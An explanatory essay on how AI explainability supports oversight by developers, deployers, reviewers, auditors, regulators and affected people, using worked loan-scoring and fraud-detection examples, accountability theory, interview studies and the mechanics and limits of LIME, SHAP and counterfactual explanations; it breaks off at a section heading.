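# How explainability enables multi-stakeholder oversight of AI systems

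## Who oversees an AI system, and what an explanation adds

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, whom to interview, and how many hours of home care a disabled person receives. Oversight means checking such a system and correcting its mistakes. An explanation is information given to someone about why the system produced a particular output or how it works in general. A system is explainable to the extent that people can get this information. The usual argument for explainability is that oversight depends on it. A loan officer who suspects a mistake needs some idea of how the system scored the applicant, and so does a judge who hears the applicant's complaint.

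Some early AI systems were easy to explain. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could show which of its rules had led to a diagnosis because people had written those rules. A machine-learning model derives its rules from past examples and stores them as numbers, often millions of them, and the engineers who trained it may be unable to trace a single decision through them. Secrecy is a separate obstacle. The State of Idaho used a formula to set care budgets under Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. When recipients challenged their cuts, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret, as Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*.

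### The parties and their powers

When a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the developer that built the model can change it by retraining it on other data, dropping an input or correcting a fault. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. It can set the score an applicant needs, restrict the model to some kinds of loan, or stop using it. A loan officer at the bank may act as reviewer, with authority to override the output in a single case but not to change the model. An auditor can inspect the system and report on it. A regulator can demand documents and impose a fine, and a court can order the bank to hand over evidence, pay compensation or abandon a practice. The applicant, as the affected person, can appeal to the bank, complain to the regulator or sue. Everyone else can protest through press campaigns, strikes and votes.

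Formal authority is a poor predictor of what these parties achieve. Pi and colleagues examined 43 real disputes over AI. Google's employees had no authority over the company's contracts, yet their protests ended its work on Project Maven, a military programme. European data protection authorities had legal authority to fine Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, but Clearview has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction. Because all 43 disputes left a public record, they are useful examples of what a party can do but weak evidence of how often it succeeds.

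It can also be hard to know whom to approach. Job seekers sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions, but the court rejected that argument. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) treats this difficulty as a case of "many hands", one of four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. So many people contribute to an outcome that nobody takes responsibility for it.

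### Bovens's model: actor and forum

Most writers on AI describe these relations using a model from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted a way to establish whether European Union institutions answered to anyone. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

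Giving an account usually takes three stages. First, the actor tells the forum what it did, what procedure it followed and what resulted, and explains why if something went wrong. The forum then questions the actor, and may doubt the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor faces consequences if the forum finds fault. Suppose a regulator asks a bank about its refusals. The bank submits a description of its model and a table of refusal rates. The regulator's staff ask why one district has twice the refusals of the next, find the answer inadequate, and order the bank to remove an input from the model. If the bank had only posted the description on its website, it would have been transparent, but Bovens would not call that accountability, because no particular forum would necessarily have examined the description.

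Bovens deliberately writes "consequences" where others write "sanctions". In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone but still obtains redress for people. An audit office exposes waste and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. The possibility of consequences is enough, even if none follow.

In *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner compared Bovens's definition of accountability with one by the political scientist Lindberg. Under Lindberg's definition, the forum may punish an actor for failing to explain its conduct, but punishment for the conduct itself is a separate matter. A bank that gave a full and honest account of a bad scoring rule would therefore satisfy Lindberg's definition, while under Bovens's the forum would still have to judge the bank.

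Some of the powers in the bank example are what Bovens calls control, a broad category that includes accountability but also orders and incentives issued in advance. A developer can retrain a model, or a loan officer override a score, without giving an account to anybody. Still, actors who expect a forum's questions often adjust their conduct beforehand. A loan officer who must later defend every override to a manager will presumably override differently from one who need not.

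Papers differ on who the actor is when the conduct in question is a computer's output. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) treats the AI itself as the actor and argues that people should be able to request information from it, discuss the information with it and sanction it, but that in too many cases they can do none of these things. *No One to Blame* (2026) follows an earlier review by Maranke Wieringa, in which the actors are people and organisations, including developers and users, who each answer to various forums for the system's design, use and outcomes.

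Wieringa's reading holds up better. People can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but they cannot fine it, and an organisation may be glad to let the software take the blame. When Air Canada faced complaints about misleading answers from its chatbot, it claimed that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The phrase "accountable AI" makes it easy to treat the software as the accountable party. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguished accountability as a virtue, a good quality that someone has, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which one party can call another to account. A system may produce excellent explanations without being part of such an arrangement.

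An explanation therefore supplies material for the first of Bovens's three stages but does not complete it, because the actor must justify as well as explain. An engineer can state exactly how far a missed payment lowers a score, but the bank has to justify lowering it that far. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for large language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) call explainability without accountability "description without judgement". They also counted which aspects of accountability the studies discuss in depth. Disclosure and oversight were the most common, and enforcement and redress the least, so researchers have given least attention to the stage at which something changes for the person affected.

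Cooper and colleagues report a common view among users of Bovens's model that explainability is necessary but not sufficient for accountability. The Idaho case complicates the claim that it is necessary. The state's claim of trade secrecy blocked scrutiny of the Medicaid formula, but it also allowed the plaintiffs to argue that they had been denied any meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they secured a court-mandated replacement. Their difficulty since then has been with the last stage, as the state had still not fully carried out the change in 2026.

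### The public as a third party

With only an actor and a forum, it is unclear what makes the forum do its job. A regulator may be short of staff, or may accept whatever the company sends. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, propose adding a third party, the public, with the means to hold the forum to account. Developers will inevitably do most of the measuring of their own systems. Metcalf and colleagues particularly worry that if developers also choose the measures, and the regulator depends on them for information, the regulator will come to judge by the developers' standards.

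The proposal borrows from American environmental law. A 1969 statute requires a company planning certain large projects to document the expected effects on water, air, wildlife and so on before it can get a permit. Opponents who think the document is inadequate can sue the agency that accepted it. They are more likely to get a hearing this way than by suing the company, which would require them to show a more direct, material harm. They can argue that the assessment left out an effect or measured it badly, or that the agency should have recommended a less harmful design. This can work even if few projects reach court, because an agency that may have to defend an assessment there has a reason to read it closely. For credit scoring, the developer or the bank would file an assessment of the model with an agency. Applicants and their organisations could read it and challenge the agency in court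 for accepting it.

Two American examples show what the third party adds. In 2022 Meta settled with the Department of Justice over discrimination in the targeting of housing advertisements. It paid a fine and accepted court supervision, but the users whom the system might have excluded gained neither information nor a right to sue. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to notify job seekers when they use an automated hiring tool and to publish an independent bias audit, and it provides access to the courts when employers fail to do so. *Taking Algorithms to Courts*, the 2023 version of the argument by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, uses these examples to distinguish a regulator that acts on the public's behalf from a rule that gives members of the public the means to act themselves.

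The weak point is the courts, which Metcalf and colleagues concede are both the main route to redress and the main obstacle to it. American federal courts require a plaintiff to show an injury that is concrete, particular to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent, and a rejected job applicant may not know that software played a part. Plaintiffs may also lack evidence. Black video makers who sued YouTube for restricting their work cited criticism of Google's filtering tools by Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team. The judge rejected this evidence because the court had no way of knowing whether YouTube, which shares a parent company with Google, used the same tools. Documentation could have settled that point, but YouTube had no duty to provide any. The proposal therefore includes a public right to review impact assessments, along with access for researchers.

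The third party is not wholly new either. Bovens described a chain in which civil servants answer to ministers, ministers to parliament, and members of parliament to voters. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge elections and add a route that does not require waiting for one. Other writers leave out the intermediary: Cooper and colleagues argue that people who have been harmed deserve a place in the forum itself, and Pi and colleagues treat those who challenge an AI system as its forum. Bovens had doubts about this because interest groups and citizens' panels often lack any power to judge and sanction.

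The 43 disputes partly support him. In the Clearview case, well-documented harm and an active coalition were not enough without a body that could enforce its rulings. But in 2020, British students took less than a year to force the government to withdraw an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, which university places depend on. The harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and the government could fall back on teachers' own assessments.

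### Kinds of explanation, with one refused loan

What the actor hands over can take quite different forms, and a small invented example makes the differences visible. A bank scores loan applicants with this formula:

Score = 40 + 0.01 × monthly income − 0.002 × debt − 8 × missed payments

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 45. One applicant earns 2,400 a month, owes 9,000 and has missed one payment. The formula gives 40 + 24 − 18 − 8 = 38, so the bank refuses.

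This formula is an interpretable model, meaning people can read how it reaches its output. The formula explains the whole model, while the line of arithmetic ending in 38 explains one decision. When nobody can read a model directly, an engineer has to compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. One method is to change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes. Another is to fit a simple formula, much like the bank's, to the model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case. Either way, the explanation is separate from the model, so its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the model does, needs checking.

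A feature attribution divides the difference between an output and a baseline among the inputs. The baseline is often an average case. Suppose the average applicant earns 3,000, owes 5,000 and has missed no payments, and so scores 60. The refused applicant scores 38, and the attribution divides the 22-point difference among the inputs.

| Input | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Share in the difference |
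|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 2,400 | 3,000 | −6 |
| Debt | 9,000 | 5,000 | −8 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| Score | 38 | 60 | −22 |

Each share is the difference in the input multiplied by its weight in the formula, so income contributes −600 × 0.01 = −6. The shares depend on whom the person is compared with. If the comparison is instead with someone who earns 2,000, owes 5,000, has missed no payments and scores 50, income contributes +4. Both attributions are correct, but someone who sees only the first, without the comparison behind it, could easily conclude that low income counts against this person whatever the comparison.

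A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Here, either an income of 3,100 or a debt of 5,500 alone would have brought the score to exactly 45. Without the missed payment, the score would have been 46, so if the bank wrongly recorded the payment as missed, it refused a loan that it should have granted under its own rule. The bank can choose which of these changes to mention.

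Contrastive explanations like this suit people who have no use for a list of weights. Kacianka borrows an example from the researcher Tim Miller, in which a program sorts small creatures into spiders and beetles. A person can follow the explanation "it has eight legs instead of six" but not the weights of a neural network.

Most applicants would recognise written reasons as an explanation. A letter might read, "Your debt is too high for your income, and you have missed a payment." The first reason is wrong, though it sounds sensible, because the formula subtracts points for debt and adds points for income without comparing the two. An applicant with ten times the income would lose just as many points for the same debt.

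Documentation covers the system over its lifetime. It includes model cards (short descriptions of what a model is for and how it performed in tests), datasheets on the training data, and logs of individual outputs. An auditor of the bank's formula would look there for the past loans used to derive the 8 points, and for any test of how often the rule turns away people who would have repaid. The bank needs this information to justify the rule, and none of the other forms contains it. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a model card describes the model at its release, and the system in use may have changed since then.

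An explanation helps the refused applicant only if it is true and reaches someone who can use it and has the power to act on it. The letter's explanation is not true. The full formula is true, but it doesn't help an applicant who cannot follow it. A loan officer who can follow it may override the 38 and lend the money, but the next applicant with one missed payment will still lose 8 points unless someone with authority over the formula also receives the explanation and decides that 8 is too many.

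## What each party needs explained, and where interests conflict

People who deal with the bank's loan formula want to know different things about it. An engineer at the developer might ask whether the 8 points for a missed payment come from faulty training data, and needs the weights and the past loans behind them to find out. The refused applicant wants to know whether the bank has the right payment history on file. One sentence saying that the bank would have lent without the missed payment is more useful to the applicant than the weights and past loans.

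The table shows these differences for the parties in the loan example. It also includes advocacy groups, such as a civil-rights organisation that acts for many affected people.

| Party | Main question | What it can do with the answer | What it knows | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | Correct the data, drop an input, retrain | Much about the model, less about lending | Weights or attributions across many cases, error reports |
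| Deployer | Does the model suit our customers, and can we defend using it? | Move the cut-off, restrict or withdraw the model | The business and its rules | Plain account of the whole model, with its limits and error rates |
| Reviewer | Should I follow this output? | Override it, consult a colleague | The field, and sometimes the person | Reasons for the single case, with a warning where the model is unreliable |
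| Auditor | Does the model work as documented, and for every group? | Report faults | Something of both the model and the field | Documentation, logs, results by group, access for testing |
| Regulator | Does the bank obey the law? | Demand changes, impose a fine | The law; technical skill varies | The same evidence, with the bank's justification |
| Affected person | Why me, and is it right? | Correct a record, appeal, reapply | Their own circumstances | Short reasons, the data used, a counterfactual, a contact |
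| Advocacy group | Does this happen to many people? | Publicise, lobby, support a lawsuit | The lives of those affected; technical skill varies | Published assessments, refusal rates by group, members' letters |

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides stakeholders into four groups ("XAI" is short for explainable AI). It rates patients and customers low in both technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. That may be accurate about what an applicant knows of credit scoring, but the applicant is also the best source on whether the payment was missed. The paper places advocacy groups with auditors because both check for fairness. However, an auditor usually has permission to inspect the model, while an advocacy group must work from published documents and whatever its members bring in. The advocacy group can compare many cases, and forty refusal letters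 may together show a pattern that no single applicant could see.

The right explanation also depends on when someone needs it, as McDermid, Jia and colleagues noted in *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021). Their list of parties includes accident investigators, courts and insurers. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model needs an account of the whole model before anyone uses it. A doctor needs reasons for one prediction while the patient waits. An investigator starts after the accident and can learn little unless someone kept the inputs and the version of the model that produced the output.

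### What people ask for in practice

Accounts of what each party needs come largely from reasoning about roles, and fewer studies examine what people actually use and want. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations, many of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. About twenty were data scientists whose teams had no explanation tools yet. The rest described how organisations used such tools. Engineers were the usual readers of the explanations, checking before release that the model relied on sensible inputs. Experts such as loan officers and content moderators were the next most common readers. People affected by the models seldom saw an explanation.

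Interviewees gave practical reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with expert judgement, sometimes because the model had picked up coincidences in its data, and some took too long to compute. One insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the method was slow and kept returning outliers that influenced every driver's premium.

Engineers' purposes still dominate in newer work. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Eighteen had wanted to debug a model, and only three mentioned regulatory compliance. Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users.

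Regulators matter far more to the twenty finance professionals whom Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI*. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a bank would not get approval without explainability. Most of the interviewees worked with European institutions, which answer to strict supervisors. One who worked under a weaker regime said that questions about how the model works did not really come up. Both samples are small, but the contrast suggests that banks explain their models to outsiders when an oversight body asks them to.

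Even inside a bank, an explanation that suits one team may need to be reworked for another. One of Evite and colleagues' interviewees showed a business team charts made with SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution. The team could not read them because it was used to regression coefficients, which are weights like those in the loan formula. The interviewee then sorted the inputs by hand into simple categories, based on whether increasing each one raised the score, lowered it or had a more complicated effect.

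The largest of the new studies, *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 250 users of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images), 94 people who build such systems and 56 who make or advise on policy. Only 28% of users said current transparency practices met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The groups wanted broadly similar things, above all accuracy and privacy, but differed more in what they could find. For example, 76% of builders knew of model cards, compared with 32% of users. The survey measured what people believed was available, so some of the shortfall may reflect existing information that users have never come across.

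Smith and colleagues also found that people's priorities changed with the task. When builders chose between models instead of judging a single answer, the share who picked at least one item such as an independent audit or public documentation rose from 56% to 77%. A job title is therefore only a rough guide to what someone needs. Nearly all of the 18 professionals in Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues' *Explainable AI* (2023) had held more than one role, and people in different roles sometimes needed the same explanation.

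Only about half of the participants in Hoffman and colleagues' study said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got, though the researchers had expected all of them to. Several did not care how the system worked as long as it worked. Those who wanted to understand it preferred trying different inputs, learning where it failed, and asking someone. They wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted, and one had learned more from a stranger's YouTube videos than from anyone at work. They asked about the data at least as often as about the model. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) cites several other studies with the same result.

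The interviewees were senior or mid-career people with postgraduate degrees, many from military or government work, and the interviews averaged 23 minutes. They could call a developer, but a refused applicant usually cannot, so the table gives that person a contact as well as reasons.

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five computer-science teachers what they would do with an explanation. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose with an AI recommendation, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant talked through a mock screen, for 72 minutes on average. Mansi and colleagues used the transcripts to build a catalogue that links 12 kinds of information to 60 actions.

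Most of the actions (2,190) were mental, such as comparing the output with what a doctor already knew. Another 270 took place in the outside world, such as calling a pharmacist, and 200 took place within the system. Participants most often mentioned information from sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines and state teaching standards. Information about how to get help or report an error led to the most action in the outside world, provided that help came in time. One teacher pointed out that a correction a semester later would be useless for placing a student now. When another learned that a model was 95% accurate, they wanted to know what happened to the other 5%.

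Participants described what they intended to do with a non-interactive screen, so the catalogue is better evidence of what people look for than of what they would do on a busy ward. It also leaves out the patients and students. None of these studies interviewed people as the subjects of an AI decision, so the table's row on affected people rests more on argument than on evidence.

### One fraud detector and its readers

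A bank's fraud detector shows how far explanation needs can diverge within one organisation. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores card payments at a European retail bank. The paper calls it a "representative system profile", so the figures describe a typical system, not one that a particular bank runs. The system scores about 4.2 million payments a day, of which 0.08% are fraudulent, and has a fifth of a second to score each one. It blocks suspicious payments or sends them to an analyst. It catches 83% of frauds, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. At those rates it would flag about 3,900 payments a day, some 1,100 of them legitimate.

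Compliance staff need tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct why the system blocked a given payment. An analyst deciding whether to release the payment needs to see quickly what looked suspicious. A customer service agent needs a one-sentence explanation that an annoyed cardholder can understand. Engineers look for clusters of false alarms across thousands of payments, for instance at one type of shop.

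Mestre and colleagues rated five explanation methods from 1 to 5 on qualities such as ease of auditing and ease of understanding. They combined the ratings into a score for each of three audiences, giving extra weight to compliance and users because the system acts without prior human approval.

| Method | Compliance | Users (analysts and agents) | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | 3.91 | 3.30 | 4.70 |
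| Counterfactual explanation | 2.76 | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Simple rules fitted to the model's outputs | 5.00 | 2.86 | 3.80 |

The other two methods did not score highest for engineers or compliance either, so Mestre and colleagues recommend a combination. The bank would compute a feature attribution for every payment, and a counterfactual when a blocked payment goes to an analyst or the cardholder disputes it. It would also extract rules once a week for the compliance files.

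The scores are less reliable than their decimal places make them look, because Mestre and colleagues set the ratings and weights themselves, drawing on earlier literature, and tested none of the explanations on analysts or cardholders. They also acknowledge that a single score for "users" combines the analyst, whose job is to read evidence, with the agent, who has to talk to the public. The case is most useful as a description of what each party needs explained.

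### Reasons to withhold an explanation

The difficulty so far has been matching explanations to each party's needs. Sometimes, though, one party benefits when another does not get the explanation it needs.

Trade secrets are the most familiar case, and the loan formula shows why a developer might worry. In the refused applicant's attribution, an income 600 below average lowered the score by 6 points, which gives a weight of 0.01. Debt 4,000 above average lowered it by 8, so its weight is 0.002, and the missed payment lowered it by another 8. The total of 38 then fixes the constant at 40. A competitor who obtained that one table, with its baseline, could copy the formula. Copying a complex model would take many more explanations, but Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, also lists easier copying as a risk of explainability. Some developers are becoming more guarded.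 Smith and colleagues cite a Stanford index of openness among developers of large general-purpose models, in which scores fell by an average of 17 points out of 100 between 2024 and 2025.

The worry justifies less secrecy than developers may claim. A counterfactual reveals much less of the formula than a full attribution does, and an auditor can inspect the weights under a duty of confidentiality. Idaho claimed that its Medicaid formula was a trade secret and withheld it from the people whose care the formula cut.

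Gaming is a stronger reason to limit explanations in the fraud case. Mestre and colleagues give a sample message telling a cardholder that the payment would have gone through if it had been below £120 and in the cardholder's home country. An honest customer learns from this why the card failed, but a fraudster who collects such messages learns to keep payments below the limit. Yet explanations are often meant to help people change their results, as Andrus, Bhatt and Xiang observed in *Multistakeholder Approaches to Explainable Machine Learning* (2020), their summary of a Partnership on AI workshop.

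The bank should welcome a change that improves what the model is supposed to measure, not just the score. An applicant who pays off 3,500 of debt becomes a safer borrower, while one who moves it into a relative's name for a week gets a better score but has the same money troubles. Secrecy towards the public is easiest to defend where inputs are easy to fake and people are expected to try to game the system, but even then it does not justify secrecy towards the bank's own analysts or its regulator.

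Explaining a decision to one person can expose another person's private information. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment would learn a lot from the file of a similar applicant who got the loan, but sharing it would compromise that applicant's privacy. The teachers in Mansi and colleagues' study wanted to read coworkers' comments about a student who "looks the same on paper". The insurer's plan to show drivers the most influential past customers raises the same problem. Removing names may not be enough, because outsiders can sometimes use explanations to infer facts about the training data. Three of the organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed raised privacy concerns. For many purposes, refusal rates by group would be enough, and an advocacy organisation can use them without seeing anyone's file.

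The deployer may also prefer an explanation that discourages complaints. If the bank tells the refused applicant only that a lower debt would have been enough, the applicant will try to save money rather than contest the decision. If the bank also mentions the missed payment, the applicant may check the records and perhaps appeal. Dhar and colleagues argue that institutions frequently tell people enough to comply with a decision but too little to challenge it, though they base this on earlier writing and don't measure how often it happens. Complaints can also give a deployer a reason to explain its decisions. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted explanations so that it could answer customer complaints, but a bank can want to settle the complaints it receives without wanting more of them.

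### One layered explanation or several

A single explanation in layers can serve all these readers. The applicant reads a sentence at the top, the loan officer opens the attribution beneath it, and the auditor continues down to the formula and the data. The consultant who spoke to Evite and colleagues takes a similar approach. The customer hears "no, because your balance is too low", and the explanation becomes more technical as an auditor or developer traces the decision back. Alternatively, each party can get a separate explanation, much as Mestre and colleagues propose for the fraud detector.

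With layered explanations, nobody has to guess in advance how much detail a reader can handle. Eleven of Hoffman and colleagues' 18 interviewees said that they or others sometimes needed to dig into technical detail. A bank that assumes applicants want only one sentence will frustrate an applicant who is an accountant and wants more.

A layered explanation works only when readers want different amounts of detail about the same decision. An auditor checking whether a bank refuses more people in one district cannot tell from more detail about a single refusal. The most detailed layers may also contain trade secrets and other people's data, so the bank would have to restrict access to them. An applicant who can see only the top layer in effect receives a separate explanation.

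Each question can have its own explanation, but the explanations may conflict. Suppose the fraud detector blocks a £150 payment to a foreign shop. The engineers' attribution gives the largest share of the score to an unfamiliar phone. The message to the cardholder mentions the amount and the country, because changing those would have let the payment through. Under the weekly rules, the system blocks foreign payments above £200. The attribution and the message can both be true, since the input that contributes most to a score need not be the only one whose change would reverse the decision. The rules are wrong about this payment, as a few simple rules can always be when they approximate a model made of 250 decision trees. A compliance officer who relied on them would tell the regulator that the bank does not block such payments.

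None of these studies tested the two approaches against each other with real readers. The fraud example suggests a compromise in which the explanations are separate but are all checked against one record of the inputs, the model version and the output. The bank can rerun the model with the changes named in the message and see whether the payment goes through. It can also check whether the weekly rules would have blocked the payments the system blocked. Such checks matter more when a bank uses a language model to turn attributions into plain words, as one of Evite and colleagues' interviewees did. Another interviewee warned that the resulting text may bear little relation to the input and needs constant checking by hand. Without such checks, a mismatch can easily go unnoticed, because the cardholder sees only the message and the compliance officer sees only the rules.

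## Whether an explanation is true to the system

Rerunning the model can confirm a counterfactual, but not a feature attribution. If a method attributes 13 points of a refusal to debt, no single rerun will show whether 13 is right, because the number depends on how the method divides up the score. This hardly matters for the loan formula, where each input adds or subtracts its own points, but it becomes a problem when inputs act together or in steps, as in most models that need a post-hoc explanation.

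Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a new model:

Score = 40 + 0.01 × monthly income, minus 26 if the applicant both owes more than 8,000 and has missed a payment

The refused applicant, who earns 2,400, owes 9,000 and has missed one payment, again scores 38 and needs 45. This model is short enough to read, which makes errors in an explanation of it easy to spot, but the applicant sees only the explanation.

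### How LIME and SHAP work

To explain one decision, the program LIME makes many copies of the applicant's data with random changes, runs each copy through the model, and fits a straight-line formula to the scores, usually counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation.

Somebody has to decide how much the copies may vary. If their debts range from 8,500 to 9,500, all of them owe more than 8,000, so the score never changes with debt and debt gets a weight of zero. The applicant would conclude that paying off debt is pointless, even though paying off 1,000 would raise the score to 64. If the debts instead range from 4,000 to 14,000, with only debt varying and all copies counting equally, the fitted line drops by about 3.7 points for every extra 1,000 owed. That at least draws attention to debt, but repaying 1,000 actually raises the score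 by either 26 points or none.

A small change in the input can also change the explanation. Suppose another applicant has the same income and payment record but owes 8,100. When the copies' debts range 500 either side of that figure, the line takes off about 37 points per 1,000 owed. Both applicants score 38, yet one learns that debt is irrelevant and the other that it is decisive. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that such instability comes from approximating a complex function with a simpler one, so better software will not remove it. Researchers have found principled ways to choose LIME's range, and these help, but in this example a narrow range hides the step and a wide one turns it into a slope.

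SHAP, the method whose charts defeated the business team in Evite and colleagues' study, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from a reference group and measures how the average output changes as each input in turn takes the applicant's own value. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders. For a model with d inputs, the share of input j is

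φ(j) = sum over all sets J of other inputs of [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J and j) − v(J) ]

Here v(J) is the average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest come from the reference group. |J| is the number of inputs in J, and the fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before j.

Suppose the reference group is only the average applicant, who earns 3,000, owes 5,000, has missed no payments and so scores 70. Raising the debt to 9,000 first doesn't change the score, because there is no missed payment yet, and adding the missed payment then lowers it by 26. In the opposite order, the missed payment changes nothing and the debt lowers the score by 26. SHAP attributes 13 points to the debt, 13 to the missed payment and 6 to income, which add up to the 32 points between 70 and 38. This is a reasonable way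 to divide the blame, but it is wrong as a forecast, because correcting the payment record would recover 26 points, not 13, and paying off the debt as well would then add nothing.

### Disagreement between methods

Two widely used explanation methods can contradict each other without either being mistaken, because they measure different things. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four attribution methods to one prediction about one person, made by a model with 12 inputs. A version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the largest share to the ninth. Bordt and colleagues argue that a person who receives only one of the four explanations has no way of knowing what the other three would have shown. This is their answer to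 specialists who might object to comparing methods that measure different properties of a model.

Explanations also vary between models that make nearly the same decisions. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that agreed on 94% of cases. Even when the two models made the same prediction for a patient, their SHAP explanations could differ. The researchers also trained two classifiers of the same kind on breast cancer data, one with the correct labels, which reached 96% accuracy, and one with random labels, which could learn nothing about cancer. More worryingly, the SHAP explanations of these two classifiers were hard to tell apart. A plausible-looking attribution is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

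These illustrations use small public datasets and don't establish how often methods disagree in practice. In some cases the methods largely agree. The deeper problem is that when they disagree, nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers can discard a method whose explanations stay the same when the model changes, but if two methods pass such checks, there is no fact about which attribution is more correct.

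### What one explanation reveals about other cases

People usually want to use an explanation of one case to draw conclusions about others. An applicant wants to know what will happen after paying off some debt, and an engineer wants to know whether similar applicants get similar treatment. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows when such conclusions are justified for models that use tabular data, such as credit models.

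They represent what the recipient knows as a set of candidate models, such as all straight-line formulas or all decision trees. Learning the applicant's score rules out every candidate that would have given a different score. Learning the explanation may rule out more. Call the candidates that fit the score P, and those that fit both the score and the explanation E. Now draw a random sample S of other people and list every pattern of scores that the candidates in each set could give them. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

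Pr( patterns of E on S are strictly fewer than patterns of P on S ) > 0

"Strictly fewer" means that E can produce only some of the patterns that P can. If the probability is zero, the explanation may have ruled out some candidates, but the recipient has learned nothing about how the model would score anyone in the sample.

Suppose a model's score depends only on debt and falls in a straight line as debt rises. An applicant who knows only the score at a debt of 9,000 cannot tell which of infinitely many lines the model follows. If an explanation adds that the slope at 9,000 is a fall of 2 points per 1,000 of debt, only one line fits, and the applicant can work out anyone's score from their debt. But if the line can also have wiggles that shift scores by up to a hundredth of a point, the slope at exactly 9,000 may come from a wiggle. The explanation then reveals nothing about the score at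 8,000, even though the scores have barely changed.

Günther and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with the common methods. A gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input at one point, and LIME is closely related to it. An anchor is a rule, such as "debt over 8,000 and a missed payment", for which a stated proportion of the cases that meet it get the same result. The depth of a decision tree is the largest number of yes/no questions it uses to reach an output.

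| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its slope | The slope and the speed at which it changes both have limits |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The depth has a limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The depth has a limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
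| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The depth has a limit, or no smaller change would reverse the decision |

The row on counterfactuals matters most to the refused applicant. Under the original loan formula, a debt of 5,500 or less would have secured the loan. In a sufficiently complex model, a debt of 5,500 might secure the loan while a debt of 5,400 would not. The applicant would still learn something from a guarantee that no smaller change would have worked. Software that generates counterfactuals rarely provides this guarantee, because it searches for a nearby case with a different result and does not prove that it has found the nearest.

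Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that anchors do not overlap. An advocacy group that gathers forty refusal letters can learn a lot from the forty decisions, but if the model could be arbitrarily complex, the attached explanations add nothing certain about anyone else's decision.

Certainty is a demanding standard. Engineers often manage with explanations that are probably right, and Günther and colleagues accept that these are useful for debugging and exploring data. They leave open whether a recipient who has seen many explanations could rule out models that are improbable but not impossible. Real models also have limited depth, but this helps only a recipient who knows the limit. Even then, the definition is easy to meet, because an explanation counts as informative if it restricts the scores of people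 almost identical to the applicant. The theorems are therefore better at showing when an explanation is uninformative than when it is good enough.

A simple way to improve an explanation is to report the range over which it holds. "You would have got the loan at any debt of 5,500 or less, if nothing else had changed" is a stronger claim than "you would have got the loan at 5,500". A bank using the original formula can confirm the stronger claim with a line of arithmetic. If a bank cannot make that claim for its own model, either the model would refuse the loan at some lower debt or the bank cannot tell whether it would.

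### When the explainer has something to lose

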